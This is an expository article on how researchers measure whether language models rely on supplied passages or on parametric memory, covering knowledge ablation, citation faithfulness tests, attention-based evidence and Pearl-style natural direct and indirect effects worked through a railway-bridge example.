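# Measuring whether language models use the context they are given: knowledge ablation and the natural indirect effect

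## Context, memory and the problem of telling them apart

A large language model can answer a question from text in its prompt or from what it learned in training. Research on context use tries to establish which of the two produced a given answer. Suppose a user pastes in a passage containing the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and asks for the capital of France, and the model answers "Paris". The answer agrees with the passage, but it also agrees with many pages in the training data, so a model that ignored the passage would have given the same answer. Someone who sees only the prompt and the answer cannot tell which source the model used.

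To find out whether a model is using a passage or its memory, researchers change the passage, run the model again and compare the results. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what to change, what to measure and how much to conclude from the difference.

### Two possible origins for one answer

A language model is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of a word) given all the tokens before it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) writes this as $p_{LM}(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$. The model generates text by drawing a token from the distribution, appending it, and repeating. It starts from the prompt, which contains the question, any instructions, and often some supplied context, meaning text for the model to draw on, such as a retrieved passage, a tool result or a stored note. The model receives all of this as a single sequence, and the same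 weights that process a passage about Paris also encode whatever the model learned about France.

A model's parametric memory is what it can produce from those weights alone. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) did much to popularize the term. Lewis and Perez paired a pretrained text generator with a searchable index of Wikipedia, which they called non-parametric memory. Their name for the combination, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), now covers almost any system in which a search step picks out a few passages and software pastes them into the prompt. The combined system had higher average accuracy than purely parametric models on three question-answering tasks, but this result doesn't show whether a particular answer came from the model's weights or the retrieved text.

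Parametric memory extends well beyond capital cities, to many questions that are supposed to require retrieved documents. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three models from 2025 the questions from three such datasets without any documents. Accuracy ranged from 31% (Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA) to 82% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 on QASC). GPT-5 answered 75% of QASC correctly without documents and about 93% with the correct documents in the prompt, so the documents added at most 18 points net. When the team rewrote the HotpotQA questions around invented people and places, and discarded any question a model could still answer without documents, GPT-5's no-context accuracy fell from 50% to 1.4%. A correct answer to one of the original questions is therefore weak evidence that the model used the documents, and it becomes weaker as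 the questions enter later training data.

### Measuring the outcome

The crudest test is whether the answer changes when the text does. But models sample their answers at random, so an answer can also change by chance. To account for this, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, collect one answer with a piece of information present and four with it absent. They count the information as influential if the answer given with it matches what the information pointed to and at most one of the four given without it does. They count it as non-influential if three or four of those answers match, or if the answer given with the information doesn't. If exactly two of the four match, they leave the case unscored.

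A yes/no outcome discards everything short of a changed answer. Log-probability keeps it. The probability of a whole response $R$, given context $C$ and question $Q$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues measure the effect of deleting part of the context as

$$\log p_{LM}(R \mid C, Q) - \log p_{LM}(R \mid C', Q),$$

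where $C'$ is the context after the deletion. The response stays the same in both terms. Nobody generates a new answer; the experimenter asks how probable the old one would have been.

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 with the passage and 0.95 without it. The model answers "Paris" either way, and removing the passage lowers the log-probability by only 0.04. For the founding year of a small museum, the two probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.002, a drop of 6.1, because the passage supplied the answer.

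The measure can mislead in two ways. If the probability of an answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its log-probability rises by 4.6, but users would rarely notice because the model almost never gives that answer in either case. And when the experimenter scores a sentence from the middle of a long response, the earlier sentences remain in place, so if one of them already contains the fact, the model still has access to it after the passage is deleted.

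### Why overlap, citations and attention are weaker evidence

Rerunning a model costs money, so people look for signs in a single run that it used the context. The most popular sign is textual support, which means that the passage contains what the answer asserts. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this corroborative attribution and observes that it is independent of the model. The same passages would support the same sentence if a different model had written it, so textual support cannot measure the process that produced the answer. Contributive attribution does bear on use, because it looks for the sources that caused the model to write the sentence.

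Low support for an answer in the retrieved text suggests that the model answered from memory, but this evidence has the same weakness. In the LongEval evaluation of scientific question answering, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored well on the official leaderboard but badly on automated measures of whether the retrieved text supported their answers. It concludes that the models found the right documents and then answered mostly from pretraining. That may well be right, but the evidence consists of support scores and a manual audit, with no rerun on altered documents. A model that misread a passage would also score badly, even though the passage caused its answer.

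A model can also cite a document it did not use. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the document also had a causal effect on it. Their example is close to the Paris case. A model that already has "Berlin" in memory can write it, then find and cite a document that mentions Berlin. They call this post-rationalization. To test for it, they took short phrases from the cited answers of Command R+, a model trained to give citations, and appended each phrase to another document. When that document was relevant but previously uncited, the model cited it 57% of the time.

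Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run with nothing planted. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When they pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt. Citations moved to the planted text in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets built from Wikipedia and 3% on one built from web pages.

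The control mattered most in a variant where they planted the words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model still cited those passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 100% when nothing was planted. Without that baseline, the 79% to 90% rate would have looked damning. Experiments that edit a prompt and count the results also need the count for the unedited prompt.

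The planting test shows that the citation is unreliable, but not where the answer came from. The model may still have taken "Heath Ledger" from the Ledger article and added its citation afterwards by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan's summary of their Wikipedia results, "one citation in seven is unfaithful", is therefore best read as a claim about how easily citations move.

Attention weights are the remaining candidate. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, uses these numbers to mix information from earlier positions into the position it is processing. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts the early evidence against treating a large weight on the passage as a sign that the model is using it. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could give identical predictions. The same year, Serrano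 and Smith found that removing heavily attended tokens often had little effect, while removing lightly attended ones was sometimes catastrophic.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased small models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24% and found no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. But they confirmed the increase only over a distance of five tokens and looked for its effects at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, so the null result is weaker than it first appears.

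Attention weights can predict the effect of removing parts of the context with little computation, once they have been calibrated against actual removals for the model in question. In *ContextCite*, a simple sum of attention weights came close to the removal-based method on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) then gave each attention head its own coefficient and fitted the coefficients to the results of actual removals. The fitted version performed about as well as methods that rerun the model many times for every example.

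### Changing the text and running the model again

The basic comparison runs the model on the same question with the supplied knowledge present and again with it absent or altered. In causal notation, $P(A \mid do(K = k))$ is the distribution of the answer $A$ when an experimenter sets the supplied knowledge $K$ to $k$, which for a language model means editing the prompt. This can differ from $P(A \mid K = k)$, the distribution among cases where $K$ happened to be $k$, because a search engine may find its best passages on the well-documented topics that models also remember best.

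For a question $q$ and an answer $a$, the quantity of interest is then

$$\log p(a \mid q, do(K = k)) - \log p(a \mid q, do(K = k')),$$

with $k$ the original knowledge and $k'$ its absence or replacement. A natural indirect effect is a difference of this kind in which the knowledge is the mediator, a variable on the path from cause to outcome. Papers differ in where they put the *do*. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, is after $P(A \mid do(Q))$, the effect of the question, and edits the external knowledge as a means of estimating it.

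When the passage changes, the rest of the prompt has to stay the same, which is easy to get wrong. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) obtains its no-context answers with an instruction to use "your own knowledge only". The study uses these answers to screen for questions the model can already answer, and the instruction is sensible for that purpose. In a causal comparison, however, the instruction would change along with the passage, and the measured difference would combine the effects of both changes.

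The choice of $k'$ also changes what is measured. Most models will still answer "Paris" if the Paris passage is deleted (knowledge ablation), but may well answer "Lyon" if it is replaced with "Lyon is the capital of France" (counterfactual replacement). The first result shows that the model did not need the passage, and the second shows that it follows the passage when the passage contradicts what it has memorized. Both can be true of the same model.

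Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, worked with exactly this situation. They studied Atlas, a retrieval-augmented model from 2023, and kept only questions that it answered correctly both with and without the passage. On such questions deletion changes no answers, by selection. Replacement changed a great many, and they concluded that the model leaned strongly towards copying. Their opening example asks for the capital of Sweden:

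| Claim in the supplied sentence | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden made Stockholm its capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Sweden made Milan its capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Swedes have known of Milan since 1634 (the sentence names Sweden) | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan has been famous since 1634 (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| Italy made Milan its capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |

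The first row on its own has the same problem as the Paris example. The second resolves it for this model and this question. In the third, the sentence mentions no capital, yet the model answers "Milan" with more confidence than it did after the outright false statement, so its answer depends on text that does not support it.

### Availability, dependence and internal computation

"The model used the passage" can mean three things, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

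The weakest claim is availability, meaning that the passage was in the prompt and the model could have used it. A log of the prompt is enough to establish this. Logs of what a system retrieved establish only availability, however relevant the passages were.

Dependence is a claim about behaviour under change, namely that the answer would have been different, or less probable, had the passage been missing or different. Reruns measure this directly. It is always relative to an outcome and to a particular change, and a passage can matter for one outcome and not another. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, remove, replace or duplicate one retrieved item at a time and track the model's stated confidence and the passages it reports using as well as its answer. Duplicating an item often left the answer alone and still shifted the confidence. (Their combined measure of behavioural change needs some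 caution in the removal runs, because a model cannot report using a passage that is no longer there, so part of the score moves automatically.)

The strongest claim is that the model internally computed its answer from the passage. Showing that the answer depends on the passage is not enough to establish this, because a passage about French politics that never names the capital could make "Paris" more likely by raising the topic, while the answer still came from the weights. The claim could also be true when a test finds no dependence. A model might copy "Paris" from the passage when the passage is present and recall it from the weights otherwise, so deleting the passage would have no effect. Zhou and colleagues state that their removal test measures "dependence, not internal reliance", and that information counts as non-influential if it only reinforces an answer the model would give anyway.

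Finding out what a model computes requires evidence from inside the model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct prompts such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" followed by a question about Uganda's capital. To see what drove the decision to cite, they copied internal states between runs with a relevant and an irrelevant document (activation patching). The decision depended largely on whether the same name, "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state when it produced the answer was not among the strongest influences. They take this to suggest that citing can run on a heuristic separate from answering. They tested only this one model on short, templated facts, and they studied the citation, so the experiment was not designed to show whether "Kampala" itself came from the document or from memory.

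## Defining the indirect effect of supplied knowledge

The natural indirect effect comes from epidemiology, where researchers want to know how much of an exposure's effect on a disease passes through an intermediate variable. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that statistically adjusting for the intermediate variable, the most common method, can give biased answers. They also showed that randomizing the exposure is not enough to separate the direct effect from the indirect one. Separating them is even harder when the exposure and the intermediate variable interact, so that part of the effect appears only when both are present.

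Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, introduced the name "natural" for effects that Robins and Greenland had already defined under other names. In one of his examples, a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin for it. The aspirin may act on the disease or change how well the drug works. One can define a direct effect of the drug by holding aspirin fixed and varying the drug. The indirect effect cannot be defined this way, because holding a variable fixed cannot block the drug's direct action while leaving the aspirin route open. Instead, one withholds the drug and gives each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken while on it. Any change in the patient's condition then comes from the aspirin.

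The effect is "natural" because each patient gets their own level of aspirin. If the experimenter instead sets one dose for everybody and varies the drug, the result is a controlled direct effect, which can be very different from the natural direct effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because this patient takes no aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect with aspirin present is not zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, Pearl's indirect effect is zero too. The drug still cures the disease, but only through its interaction with aspirin. A retrieved passage can come close to this case, because it is of little use to a model without instructions on what to look for in it.

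### The question, the passage and the answer

To apply this to a language model, put the question $Q$ in place of the drug, the supplied knowledge $K$ in place of the aspirin, and the answer $A$ in place of the patient's recovery. In a retrieval system the question affects the answer by two routes:

$$Q \to K \to A \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q \to A.$$

The question affects the answer through $K$ because search software uses the question to choose a passage, and the passage affects the answer. The question also affects the answer directly, because the model reads it in the prompt and responds from parametric memory.

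The actual question is $q$, and $q^*$ is a reference value, such as a neutral prompt that does not ask for the fact. $K(q)$ is the knowledge the software supplies for $q$, and $K(q^*)$ is what it would supply for $q^*$. $Y(q,k)$ is a number that describes the answer, such as the probability of a particular answer, when the question is $q$ and the knowledge is $k$. The definitions use nested counterfactuals, in which one hypothetical contains another. For example, $Y(q, K(q^*))$ describes the answer when the model receives the actual question with the knowledge that the software would have supplied for the reference prompt.

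In *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020) suggest picturing the exposure as two exposures that always occur together, one acting only through the mediator and the other acting in every other way. For patients this is a thought experiment, because nobody can observe what would happen if the two differed. A retrieval system almost literally has two exposures, because the software sends the question once to the search engine and once to the model, and an experimenter can send a different text to each.

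### A worked example

Suppose a user asks what year a minor railway bridge opened, and the right answer is 1889. The reference prompt $q^*$ is "Name a year." The search software supplies a passage about the bridge ($k$) for the user's question and nothing ($k^*$) for the reference prompt. The outcome is the probability that the model answers "1889". The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Passage present ($k$) | Passage absent ($k^*$) |
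|---|---|---|
| Question about the bridge ($q$) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "Name a year" ($q^*$) | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Without the passage, the model gives the right year for the bridge from memory 60% of the time. When it has the passage but isn't asked about the bridge, it still gives the year from the passage 20% of the time.

Every effect in this literature is a difference between two of these four cells:

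| Effect | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | $Y(q,K(q)) - Y(q^*,K(q^*))$ | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 |
| Natural (or pure) direct effect | $Y(q,K(q^*)) - Y(q^*,K(q^*))$ | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 |
| Pure indirect effect | $Y(q^*,K(q)) - Y(q^*,K(q^*))$ | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Total indirect effect | $Y(q,K(q)) - Y(q,K(q^*))$ | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Total direct effect | $Y(q,K(q)) - Y(q^*,K(q))$ | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 |

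The natural direct effect is the effect of asking the question about the bridge instead of prompting with "Name a year", without supplying the passage. Both indirect effects are effects of supplying the passage while keeping the prompt fixed. The prompt is "Name a year" for the pure indirect effect and the question about the bridge for the total indirect effect.

The natural direct effect and the total indirect effect add up to the total effect, 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85. So do the pure indirect effect and the total direct effect, 0.15 + 0.70 = 0.85. But the natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect add up to only 0.70. The missing 0.15 is the interaction:

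$$Y(q,k) - Y(q,k^*) - Y(q^*,k) + Y(q^*,k^*) = 0.90 - 0.60 - 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.15.$$

The passage raises the probability of "1889" by 0.30 when the user has asked about the bridge and by 0.15 when the user has not. The extra 0.15 requires both the question and the passage, so it can't be attributed to either route alone. A "total" effect includes this extra 0.15, unlike a "pure" effect, so adding both total effects would count it twice and give 1.00.

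The choice of definition matters most when someone reports a percentage. With these numbers, either 35% (0.30 out of 0.85) or 18% (0.15 out of 0.85) of the question's effect went through the passage, depending on the definition of the indirect effect. Nguyen and colleagues do not count this as a flaw, because reporting a single percentage requires assuming that the effect splits into two parts that do not interact, and they call that assumption arbitrary.

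### Probabilities, log-probabilities and averages

The interaction also depends on the scale. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) notes that the same decomposition works for ratios if the effects are multiplied instead of added. In the bridge example, the total effect as a ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18. The natural direct effect is 0.60/0.05 = 12 and the total indirect effect is 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, so their product is 18.

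Many studies of context use report differences in log-probability, which are the logarithms of these ratios. On this scale the total indirect effect is log 1.5, or 0.41, and the pure indirect effect is log 4, or 1.39. This reverses their order. The passage has the larger effect on probability when the user asks the question, but the larger effect on log-probability under "Name a year", because going from 0.05 to 0.20 multiplies the probability by 4, while going from 0.60 to 0.90 multiplies it by only 1.5. The interaction also changes sign, from +0.15 to −0.98. A claim that the question and the passage "reinforce" each other therefore means little unless the scale is known, as does a comparison between a total indirect effect in one study and a pure one in another.

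Averaging can also hide effects. Pearl defines his effects for a single case, then averages them over a population. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of eight imaginary students in a college preparation programme that may work by raising their self-awareness. One student, Ben, has a readiness score of 8 without the programme and 7 with it. If he took the programme but his self-awareness stayed at its old level, he would score 6. The programme's direct effect on him is therefore −2 (from 8 to 6), and its indirect effect is +1 (from 6 to 7). Across the eight students, the direct effects range from −2 to +3 but average only 0.5.

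The effects on different questions can cancel in the same way. Suppose passages raise the probability of the right answer by 0.4 on half of a test set and lower it by 0.4 on the other half. The average indirect effect is then zero, even though the model's answers depended on the passage every time.

### What removing the passage measures

In the bridge example, the knowledge ablation lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60 while the question stays the same. The difference of 0.30 is the total indirect effect, which papers often call the natural indirect effect.

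The name "natural indirect effect" is ambiguous because the literature has used it for both versions. Pearl's formula holds the cause at its reference value, which gives the pure indirect effect. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) holds the treatment at its actual value, which gives the total indirect effect, and mentions the other version as an alternative. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* also uses the total version. It says that Pearl adopted Robins and Greenland's definitions of the "pure direct" and "total indirect" effects and renamed them, which is right for the direct effect but does not match Pearl's formula for the indirect effect. Nguyen and colleagues avoid "pure" and "total" because "total indirect effect" is too easily confused with "total effect". They write NIE(0·) and NIE(1·) instead, where the digit is the value at which the exposure is held.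 It is safest to ignore the label and check which question was in the prompt when the passage changed.

Measuring the pure indirect effect requires running the model without the user's question, once with the passage and once without it. Ordinary ablation studies include neither run. Comparing them would show how far the passage shifts the model towards "1889" when nobody has asked about the bridge. That could matter to someone worried about stray text affecting unrelated answers, but it is little help in judging whether the model used the passage to answer the question.

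Nguyen and colleagues reach a compatible recommendation by different reasoning. They propose the natural direct effect plus the total indirect effect when a researcher takes the direct effect for granted and wants to know whether there is also a mediated effect. Researchers studying context use are usually in this position, since nobody doubts that the model responds to the question. Nguyen and colleagues propose the other pairing when the mediated effect is taken for granted and the direct effect is in doubt, and both pairings when the aim is only to describe.

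An ablation matches the formal definition only if the altered prompt contains $K(q^*)$, the knowledge that the reference prompt would have brought in. In the bridge example, the search returns nothing for the reference question "Name a year", so the altered prompt should leave the knowledge slot empty. If the reference were a question about another bridge, the search would return a passage about that bridge, and the matching experiment would swap one passage for the other. Replacing "1889" with "1902" in the original passage matches the definition only if some reference question would have retrieved the false version. Otherwise, the edit still measures a causal effect of the knowledge on the answer, but that effect isn't strictly a natural indirect effect of the question.

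*Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) still sets out the natural effects in this form, and builds an alternative. It starts from the objection that ordinary counterfactuals override one step of a causal process while everything before it stays the same. Critics call these overrides "small miracles". Backtracking counterfactuals instead leave every step intact and suppose that the background circumstances were different. The objection is weaker for prompts than for patients, because an experimenter who deletes a passage does override the retrieval step.

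### Pearl's minus sign

Pearl's own decomposition looks odd at first sight, because it contains a subtraction:

$$TE(q^* \to q) = NIE(q^* \to q) - NDE(q \to q^*).$$

The direct effect on the right is for the reverse change, from the actual question $q$ back to the reference prompt. Because this change starts at $q$, the knowledge stays at $K(q)$, the bridge passage. In the example, the reverse direct effect is 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the pure one, 0.15, so the total effect is 0.15 − (−0.70) = 0.85.

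He also gives the mirror image:

$$TE(q^* \to q) = NDE(q^* \to q) - NIE(q \to q^*).$$

To find the reverse indirect effect in this example, we keep the question about the bridge and remove the passage, which gives 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30. Subtracting this from the direct effect gives 0.55 − (−0.30) = 0.85.

A knowledge ablation measures that reverse indirect effect. The experimenter starts from the full prompt and removes the passage, and the probability falls by 0.30. A paper can call this change a natural indirect effect in Pearl's sense if it treats the full prompt as the starting point and keeps the minus sign. The total indirect effect is the same quantity with the opposite sign.

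In a linear model, the effect of a change is proportional to its size, so the reverse change has the same effect with the opposite sign. The subtraction therefore becomes the familiar sum of a direct and an indirect effect. The pure and total versions are also equal, which is why older work that used linear regression without interaction terms could refer to "the" indirect effect. There is no reason to expect these simplifications to hold for a language model.

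### Other choices of cause

Treating the question as the cause makes sense when the question determines what the search software retrieves. In many experiments, however, the experimenter pastes in a passage by hand or the benchmark supplies one with every question, so the question does not cause the passage to appear.

For these experiments a simpler description is available. Let the cause be a retrieval switch, $S$, that is either on or off, and keep the question fixed. The switch has no route to the answer except through the knowledge:

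$$S \to K \to A.$$

The model answers "1889" with probability 0.90 when the switch is on and 0.60 when it is off, so the total effect is 0.30. The direct effect is zero, because flipping the switch while holding the knowledge fixed doesn't change what the model receives. The pure and total indirect effects are therefore both 0.30, and the ambiguity over names goes away.

This description gives the same number as the total indirect effect of the question, but it needs no neutral prompt and no decision about what the search would have returned for one. The switch must change only the knowledge, because an added instruction to answer from memory would let the switch affect the answer directly.

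The phrase changes meaning more when the supplied context is the cause and an internal state of the model is the mediator. For example, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) edit a word in a sentence and measure how much of the change in the model's prediction passes through particular neurons or attention heads. They also call this the natural indirect effect, and it is a pure one because they hold the text at its original value. Applied to the bridge passage, their method would measure how much of the passage's influence passes through one component. A single attention head could have an indirect effect of zero even if the passage as a whole raised the probability of "1889" by 0.30.

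### Two systems that keep different effects

Some researchers have used these effects to choose a model's answers as well as to measure what influenced them. They run the model twice, subtract one set of scores from the other, and output the answer with the largest difference. To choose which effect to keep, they must decide which influence counts as a fault.

In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) studied visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. Models of that period often ignored the image. On an early version of the main dataset, answering "tennis" to every question about sport was right about 40% of the time, and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right about 90% of the time. The team treated answering from the question alone as the direct effect of the question on the answer. Their mediator, $K$, is the model's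 internal combination of image and question rather than a retrieved passage, but it has the same place in the diagram. They subtracted the natural direct effect of the question from the total effect and kept the total indirect effect.

They chose the total indirect effect over the pure one because a question contains helpful information as well as bias. "What color are the bananas?" can bias a model toward answering "yellow" without looking at the image, but it also indicates that the answer should be a colour. The pure indirect effect blanks out the question, which removes the helpful information along with the bias.

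The algebra shows how small the change is. An earlier system called RUBi trained a question-only branch beside its main branch and discarded the question-only branch at test time. In training, it scored each answer as $z_k \cdot \sigma(z_q)$, where $z_k$ comes from the branch that sees both the image and the question, $z_q$ comes from the question alone, and $\sigma$ squeezes a number into the range from 0 to 1. With a constant $c$ standing in for an absent input, the two indirect effects are

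$$\text{pure: } (z_k - c)\,\sigma(c), \qquad \text{total: } (z_k - c)\,\sigma(z_q).$$

The pure version multiplies every answer's $z_k$ by the same constant, so it ranks answers by $z_k$ alone, as RUBi did in practice. The total version multiplies each answer's $z_k$ by how plausible that answer is given the question.

Switching RUBi to the total indirect effect raised its accuracy from 47.1% to 54.7% on VQA-CP v2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. On the ordinary dataset, VQA v2, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.2% to 60.5%. The gain came mainly from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 69% to 90%. Accuracy on open-ended questions, where a hint like "the answer is a colour" ought to help most, fell from 43.2% to 42.0%. In the team's own best system, using the total indirect effect instead of the main branch alone did raise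 accuracy on open-ended questions, from 42.0% to 45.6%, so the evidence for their reasoning is mixed.

The way the test was built may also explain part of the yes/no gain. In a follow-up paper, *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, Niu and Zhang (2021) point out that many such methods assume the test answers will differ from the training answers, and lose accuracy when this assumption fails.

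Borrowing the definitions in *Counterfactual VQA* raises two further complications. First, the image also has a direct route to the answer in the paper's full diagram. The subtraction removes the image and the combined knowledge together, so what Niu and colleagues call the total indirect effect includes the image's direct contribution. Second, the result depends heavily on what replaces a missing input. The networks could not accept an empty input, so the team substituted a learned constant that gave every possible answer the same score. Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 was 55.1% with this constant, 38.1% with a substitute based on the frequency of answers in the training data, and 27.5% with a separate learned value for each answer. The same trained system scored 48.3% when the team used only its main branch, without the subtraction, and the plain baseline network scored 38.5%.

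In their follow-up, Niu and Zhang applied the same reasoning to text passages, where the bias came from the passage itself. A reading model trained on data where the answer is always in the first sentence learns to pick its answer from the first sentence. This is a direct effect of the passage, so they removed it, whereas the earlier work had removed the direct effect of the question. Reducing the passage's direct effect improves such a system.

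Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, studied chatbots that use the dialogue history to retrieve a piece of knowledge, then use both to generate a response. They treated the history as the cause and the knowledge as the mediator, and split the total effect into a total direct effect and a pure indirect effect. They kept the direct effect rather than the indirect one.

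They did so because they saw the retrieved knowledge as a source of error. A search may return a passage about the wrong thing, or one with a relevant sentence and several distracting ones, and the chatbot may then repeat any of it. They wanted a quantity that favours responses suited to the conversation over responses that the knowledge would have produced on its own. They preferred the total direct effect to the pure one because the pure version measures the history's influence with the knowledge absent, so a chatbot that followed it would lose the benefit of retrieval. The total version keeps the knowledge in place on both sides of the subtraction and so includes its interaction with the history.

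At each step of a response, their method picks the token $w$ that maximizes

$$p(w \mid d, k) - \lambda\, p(w \mid d^*, k),$$

where $d$ is the full history, $d^*$ is a reduced one, and both probabilities also depend on the response so far. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks to 30% of its previous value with every token, so the subtraction acts almost entirely on the first few. The reduced history is not empty either. It retains the user's latest message, because the second run would otherwise not produce anything like a reply. The method therefore measures the effect of the earlier turns of the conversation, and the effect of the question itself cancels out.

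Human annotators judged 46% of responses from GLM, a Chinese model with 10 billion parameters, to be factual without the subtraction and 62% with it. The share containing false information fell from 39% to 17%. The smaller Transformer-XL also improved, but its share of responses with no information rose from 26% to 34%. When people chatted freely with GLM, the subtraction reduced factual errors by only about 15%. These results support the method as a way to reduce errors in models of that generation. However, the experiments only compare each model with and without the subtraction, so they do not show that the total direct effect was a better choice than some other effect.

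In the bridge example, the subtraction in *Counterfactual VQA* corresponds to 0.90 − 0.60, a total indirect effect, and Yu and colleagues' subtraction corresponds to 0.90 − 0.20, a total direct effect. Both results include the interaction, but a total direct effect does not show whether a model used the passage. Suppose another model ignores passages and answers "1889" with probability 0.90 when the user asks about the bridge and 0.05 otherwise. Its total direct effect is 0.85, higher than the first model's 0.70, but its total indirect effect is zero.

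## Which assumptions hold for language models and which do not

All four probabilities were available in the bridge example, but one is always missing in a study of patients. The total indirect effect requires $Y(q,K(q^*))$, which for Pearl's drug is the outcome for a patient who takes the drug with the amount of aspirin they would have taken without it. Doctors can give a patient the drug and any dose of aspirin, but they can't know what dose that patient would have chosen off the drug. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an ordinary trial compares two observable conditions, while a mediation analysis has to compare an observable condition with one that does not exist. Researchers therefore estimate the missing quantity from other patients, which requires strong assumptions.

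With a language model, the missing quantity is the answer to a prompt that anyone with access to the model can run, so most of the assumptions are unnecessary. A few still apply in a different form, and nearly all of them are needed again when the only data are logs of past conversations.

### What medicine and social science assume

Mittinty and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models*, list four conditions that together are enough to recover the natural effects from data. Here they are in the notation of the previous section, where $X$ stands for whatever background facts the researchers have measured and $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of":

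| Condition | Formal statement | How it could fail for the drug and aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No unmeasured confounding of cause and outcome | $Y(q,k) \perp Q \mid X$ | Doctors give the drug to sicker patients, who recover more slowly anyway |
| No unmeasured confounding of cause and mediator | $K(q) \perp Q \mid X$ | Doctors give the drug to patients who are prone to headaches |
| No unmeasured confounding of mediator and outcome | $Y(q,k) \perp K \mid Q=q, X$ | Patients with more severe disease take more aspirin |
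| Cross-world independence | $Y(q,k) \perp K(q^*) \mid X$ | Patients who would take aspirin off the drug are also those who respond badly on it |

The four assumptions cannot all hold if the cause changes something that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose the drug disturbs sleep, and tired patients take more aspirin and recover more slowly. Measuring sleep does not solve the problem, because we still cannot observe how a patient would recover with the sleep they get on the drug and the aspirin they would have taken after sleeping normally.

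If the conditions do hold, the missing average follows from the mediation formula:

$$E[Y(q,K(q^*))] = \sum_k E[Y \mid Q=q, K=k]\; P(K=k \mid Q=q^*).$$

The formula takes the outcomes of patients on the drug at each dose of aspirin and weights them by how common that dose is among patients off the drug. If there are background facts to account for, one applies the formula within each group of patients who share them and averages the results.

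Randomizing the cause satisfies only the first two conditions. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, illustrate this with an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One newscast presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The experimenters thought the second would make students less tolerant of the Klan by making them care more about order. They randomized which newscast each student watched but could not randomize how much each student cared about order. Conservative students may have cared more about order and also been more sympathetic to the Klan, whichever newscast they saw.

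Imai and colleagues call their version of the requirements sequential ignorability. The cause has to be as good as random given the background facts, and the mediator has to be as good as random given those facts and the cause. They stress that even a randomized experiment cannot test this directly, so they recommend calculating how much a hidden confounder would change the result.

### The dispute over cross-world independence

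Sequential ignorability includes a cross-world condition, because it must hold even when the outcome and the mediator belong to different values of the cause. Critics object to this condition most. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, explain that a trial could randomize both the drug and the aspirin, which would expose ordinary confounding between aspirin and recovery. It could not expose a cross-world dependence, because researchers would have to keep a patient off the drug, record how much aspirin the patient took, and then give the same patient the drug with that dose of aspirin, as though the first part had never happened. *A First Course in Causal Inference* also says that "no physical experiment can ensure" the condition.

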